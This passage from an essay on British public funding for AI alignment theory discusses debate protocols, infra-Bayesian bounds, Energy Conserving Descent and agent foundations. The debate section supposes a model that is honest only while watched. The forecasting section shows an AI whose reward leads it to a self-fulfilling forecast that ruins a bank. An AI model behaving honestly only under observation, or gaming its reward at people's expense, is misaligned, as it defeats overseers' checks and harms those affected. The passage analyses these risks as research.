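| Verified network component | One program | The hardware and the attacker | Worst case: every input | A break-in by a route the proof should have closed | Operators of infrastructure |
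| Energy-conserving training | A learning process | Chaotic motion through the possible networks | Typical case: a probability for each outcome | Trained networks that do not follow the predicted probabilities | AI developers |

The view that this is a different kind of theory is strongest on testing. No finite record can show that a reasoner is not a logical inductor, because the definition limits only what a trader can win over unlimited time. A reasoner could assign bad probabilities to the first billion digits of π and still meet the definition. The battery certificate, by contrast, puts the chance of a fire at 1.7% or less, so at most about 17 fires would be expected among 1,000 such batteries. If 40 caught fire, engineers would have good reason to reject their model of the battery.

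Debate is testable too, but the test could require a very large number of debates. In the earlier five-round example, an honest prover's guaranteed average payoff was only 1/4,096. If the payoff from a single debate typically varies by 0.3 either way, a developer would need about six million judged debates to tell that average from zero. A mathematician might settle the matter without training a model. UK AISI asks researchers either to remove one of the factors that make the estimator so large or to prove that the bound is tight. A proof that the estimator must be that large would count heavily against the protocol.

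The difference between worst-case and typical-case guarantees gives less support to the view that the newly funded work is a different kind of theory, because theorists in both periods wanted worst-case guarantees for much the same reason. The UK AI Security Institute quotes Andrea Lincoln, one of the Alignment Project's advisers, saying that provable guarantees suit problems where "your solution must be robust to optimization pressure". She means that a capable system may search for any gap in its safeguards, so a safeguard that works in most cases is not enough. MIRI's theorists also worried that a powerful system would turn small mistakes into disasters.

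The infra-Bayesian regret bound complicates the claim that newly funded theory breaks cleanly with the older kind. Like logical induction, it concerns an ideal learner, and MIRI praised the framework in 2020, yet both ARIA and AISI have funded it. It is easier to test than logical induction because it limits the learner's losses over a fixed number of rounds. Kosoy and Pathak have already found that some very natural problems are intractable, so the people developing the approach can discover ways in which it fails.

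Debate also predates the British funding. Irving, Christiano and Amodei published their result about PSPACE in 2018, so complexity theory was already part of alignment research. The payoffs in the 2025 protocol resemble the bets in logical induction. The theory with the newest subject matter is about certificates and verified software, which engineers outside alignment had used for years.

### Energy-conserving training

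Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli's project at Stanford is harder to classify. It studies Energy Conserving Descent (ECD), a method for training neural networks that Silverstein, a theoretical physicist, developed with G. Bruno De Luca. The method comes with a formula for how likely training is to reach each possible network, and experiments can check the formula's predictions.

Training adjusts a network's numbers to reach a low loss. If the possible settings are pictured as a landscape where height is the loss, the usual methods behave like a ball rolling downhill with friction. The ball stops in some valley, but it is hard to predict which one. ECD removes the friction and makes the ball heavier as it descends. Since its total energy stays the same, the ball slows down on low ground and spends most of its time there.

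De Luca, Gatti and Silverstein (2023), in *Improving Energy Conserving Descent for Machine Learning*, calculated how the ball divides its time. If its motion is chaotic enough, the probability of finding it at a setting Θ is proportional to

(F(Θ) − F₀)^(−ηd/2).

Here F(Θ) is the loss at that setting, F₀ is a guess at the lowest possible loss, d is the number of parameters, and η is a number the developer chooses. A higher η concentrates the results more strongly at low loss.

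For example, suppose a network has 100 parameters and training can end in either of two regions. The loss is 0.10 above F₀ in region A and 0.11 above F₀ in region B, but B is 10% wider in every direction, which gives it about 13,800 times the volume. According to the formula, B's greater volume exactly cancels its higher loss when η = 2, so training is equally likely to end in either region. Training is about 117 times as likely to end in B as in A when η = 1, and about 117 times as likely to end in A as in B when η = 3.

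A developer could therefore choose how much weight to give fit relative to volume. This matters for alignment because, as in singular learning theory, the solution with more volume may be misaligned. But adjusting η helps only if the aligned solution fits the training data better. If both solutions fit equally well, the one with more volume is favored whatever η the developer chooses.

The formula also depends on the ball exploring widely enough, and De Luca and colleagues warn that chaos can fail to develop or take too long. They encourage chaos by turning the ball slightly in a random direction after every step. Training on small batches of data also changes the ball's energy, because each batch changes the landscape, so they rescale the ball's momentum at each step to restore the original energy where they can. On a range of small and medium-sized tasks, their method did about as well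 as the best standard optimiser or better.

Because nothing drains the ball's energy, it cannot come to rest in a poor valley. *Classical and Quantum Speedups for Non-Convex Optimization via Energy Conserving Descent* (2026) estimates how long it takes to move from a poor valley to the best one. For ordinary gradient descent with noise, the time grows exponentially with the square of the distance between the valleys. If the exponent is 5, doubling the distance makes the time about 1.6 million times longer. For energy conserving descent (ECD), doubling the distance makes it at most about four times longer, ignoring a logarithmic factor. These estimates are for a simple landscape with two minima, which is very different from a language model's.

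ECD at first did badly on language models. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam, 2026) traces the problem to a symmetry in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. To measure how relevant one word is to another, a transformer multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. For the lists (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the total is 0.6. Rotating both lists by 90 degrees gives (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6), and the total is still 0.6. Training can therefore rotate many of the network's numbers without changing what the network does.

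In physics, a symmetry of this kind implies that some quantity stays constant. For rotations, it is angular momentum, which keeps a planet circling the sun instead of falling in. ECD has no friction, so it can similarly waste its energy by circling when it should descend. The constant quantities also limit where the ball can go, which undermines the chaos the formula requires. Silverstein and colleagues argue that this is enough to do serious harm, even though the symmetric directions make up only about 0.5% of the parameters in the model they studied.

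Their remedy adds random numbers, redrawn for every batch, to two of the lists in each part of the network that compares words, so that no rotation leaves the network the same. They tested it on models the size of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. With the change, the average loss under ECD across four training runs fell from 3.88 to 3.39. The theory also implied that the change should help optimisers that respect the symmetry more than it helps AdamW, a standard optimiser that does not. In the best of two runs for each optimiser, loss fell by 0.16 to 0.58 for the three that roughly respect the symmetry and rose by 0.15 for AdamW.

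Experimental researchers want this kind of prediction from theory, because the results could easily have contradicted it. However, when Silverstein and colleagues switched to a more common type of artificial neuron, the remedy reduced the loss by only 0.03. Even without it, those networks reached a loss of 3.17, lower than any of the repaired networks in the first test. The symmetry therefore cannot be the main reason the first set of networks did so badly. The models' scores on logic puzzles rose by about 5 percentage points on average, but the changes ranged from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 21, and the average gain was not statistically significant.

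None of these tests shows that developers can steer a model towards aligned behaviour. A lower loss suggests that ECD is an efficient optimiser, but the safety case for it depends on the predicted probabilities being accurate. A more direct test would train a small network 1,000 times on a task with two known solutions. If the formula gave one solution an 80% chance and it appeared in 500 of the 1,000 runs, either the formula would be wrong for that network or the optimiser would not have explored enough.

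Silverstein and colleagues credit the Simons Foundation's programmes, not AISI, for supporting Silverstein's work on the paper. *Optimizers for Stabilizing Likelihood-free Inference* (2025) had already applied ECD to neural networks that analyse particle-physics data. With the Stanford grant, AISI has funded work to find out whether a theory from another field helps with alignment, and the work keeps that field's practice of checking the theory by experiment.

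### The complaint that nobody is studying goals

Some people who favour agent foundations would say that all this theory, whether its tools are old or new, misses the central problem, which is what goals a very capable system will have and how anyone could choose them. *wonder about the hard parts of the alignment problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this argument about scalable oversight in general, without discussing the British programmes. It argues that if a capable mind consists of many parts that check one another, the checks do not determine what goals the whole system pursues, even if they prevent any part from taking over. Its author doubts that anyone can have good reason to expect a system to pursue the right objective without solving agent foundations or otherwise understanding minds well enough.

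MIRI had reached a similar judgement about most alignment research by January 2024, before the Alignment Project existed. The complaint applies quite well to debate. An equilibrium theorem describes which answers earn a reward, but two systems can earn the same reward for different reasons. One may be honest because training made it so, and the other because honesty is rewarded while people are checking. Buhl and colleagues have to rely on continued training and an isolated data centre partly because their argument does not show which kind of system they have.

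It applies less well to a gatekeeper. In his original plan, Dalrymple assumed that nobody would know the AI's goals, and required a proof about the consequences of its actions instead. If the world model and specification were good enough, an AI with bad goals could do little harm through the gatekeeper. Researchers who think such models are impossible for most important tasks will want a theory of goals, while those who think they are feasible can postpone one. The disagreement is partly about how much of the world people can model, which research on agent foundations cannot settle alone.

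The older theorems didn't solve the problem of goals either. Logical induction concerns beliefs, and the usual regret bound takes the learner's reward as given, so a courier with a perfect regret bound will deliver whatever its designer rewards it for delivering. Agent-foundations researchers can fairly answer that one has to understand beliefs and learning before goals, and that they wanted to go further. This supports their long-term plan, but it doesn't show that the theorems they had already proved were closer to the central problem than the new ones are.

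The Alignment Project also funds some research on how bad goals arise. Stanford MS&E lists one such project, Ben Van Roy's "A Mathematical Model of Misalignment". If it succeeds, the model could address the complaint more directly than a theorem about debate. A model of how training goes wrong would not give designers a method for preventing those failures, but they would need such a model to judge any proposed method.

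Some of the questions in the fund's agenda come directly from older alignment research. UK AISI asks what to reward when reporting the probability of an event changes that probability, and cites earlier work including a 2017 paper by Armstrong and O'Rorke. Suppose an AI earns more reward for more accurate forecasts, and a newspaper asks it whether a bank will fail this week. If it announces a 99% chance, customers panic and the bank fails 99% of the time. If it announces 10%, most customers stay calm and the bank fails 10% of the time.

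Both forecasts are accurate in that the announced chance matches the real one. But a standard scoring rule penalises squared error, which averages 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the first forecast and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the second. Training would therefore favour the first forecast, which ruins the bank, although nobody gave the AI a goal of harming banks. In this example, a researcher can study unwanted incentives with a few lines of algebra, much as theorists did before 2024.

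### Who designed the programmes and who received the grants

Several of the people who shaped the theory programmes have long records in alignment. Irving and Christiano helped invent debate, and Kosoy's research came out of agent foundations. Dalrymple had noted the overlap between infra-Bayesianism and theoretical computer science, so he had little reason to see them as rival traditions.

But UK AISI also wanted newcomers. Irving (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, invited users of the Lean proof checker to a meeting in London that October. He wanted to get more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics, other theory and software verification to work on safety, including "people who have not worked in the space before". He thought verification experts could harden the software that safety depends on, such as a firewall, or formalise mathematical results about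 safety, such as a theorem about debate.

*Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, written by an outside reader, calls the agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad". UK AISI says it chose underrated areas, which could mean areas the community had lost interest in, such as idealised agents, or areas it had never paid much attention to, such as auction theory. People can also support the fund without preferring proofs. Buck Shlegeris, another adviser, runs Redwood Research, which is known for experiments on controlling AI, and he backs the project because technical research can clarify and reduce the risks.

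The 12 Alignment Project grants used earlier to estimate theory's share also give a rough idea of who received the money. Three went to groups that already worked on AI safety: ARC, LawZero and the researchers in Tübingen. Economists lead two, and physicists lead or co-lead two more. Another three rely mainly on statistics or are led by a statistician. The remaining two, led by Van Roy and Zhijing Jin, come from engineering and computer science.

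By that count, nine of the 12 projects come mainly from other fields, but a researcher's department doesn't reliably show whether she is new to alignment. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists Ganguli as a recipient of interpretability funding. At least four of the 12 projects therefore include someone with earlier funding or research in AI safety, and some of the other grantees may have too. The sample supports UK AISI's claim to have attracted researchers from several disciplines, but it is too small and selective to show that most of the grantees were new to alignment.

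ARIA's theory projects are a clearer sign of new people entering the field. Of the 22 projects on the list published by Dalrymple's programme, 16 have leaders at universities, and ARIA describes their expertise as including dynamical systems, imprecise probability, category theory, type theory and proof theory. Fourteen of the project titles don't mention AI, machine learning or neural networks. Some of these, such as "Monoidal Coalgebraic Metrics" and "Syntax and Semantics for Multimodal Petri Nets", could be the titles of computer science projects unrelated to alignment. Kosoy's "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety" is the project most obviously linked to agent foundations.

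If ARIA's theory projects received about £7m over two years, the average award would be around £320,000. If Kosoy's award was average and AISI gave her group £1m, the size of the largest grant in the Alignment Project's first round, the total would be about £1.3m, or 7% of the £18m that went to theory on the narrow definition. Other grants could raise that share, including ARC's if its work is counted as part of the older tradition. On these figures, agent foundations has gained some public money, but most of the theoretical funding went to other kinds of mathematics.
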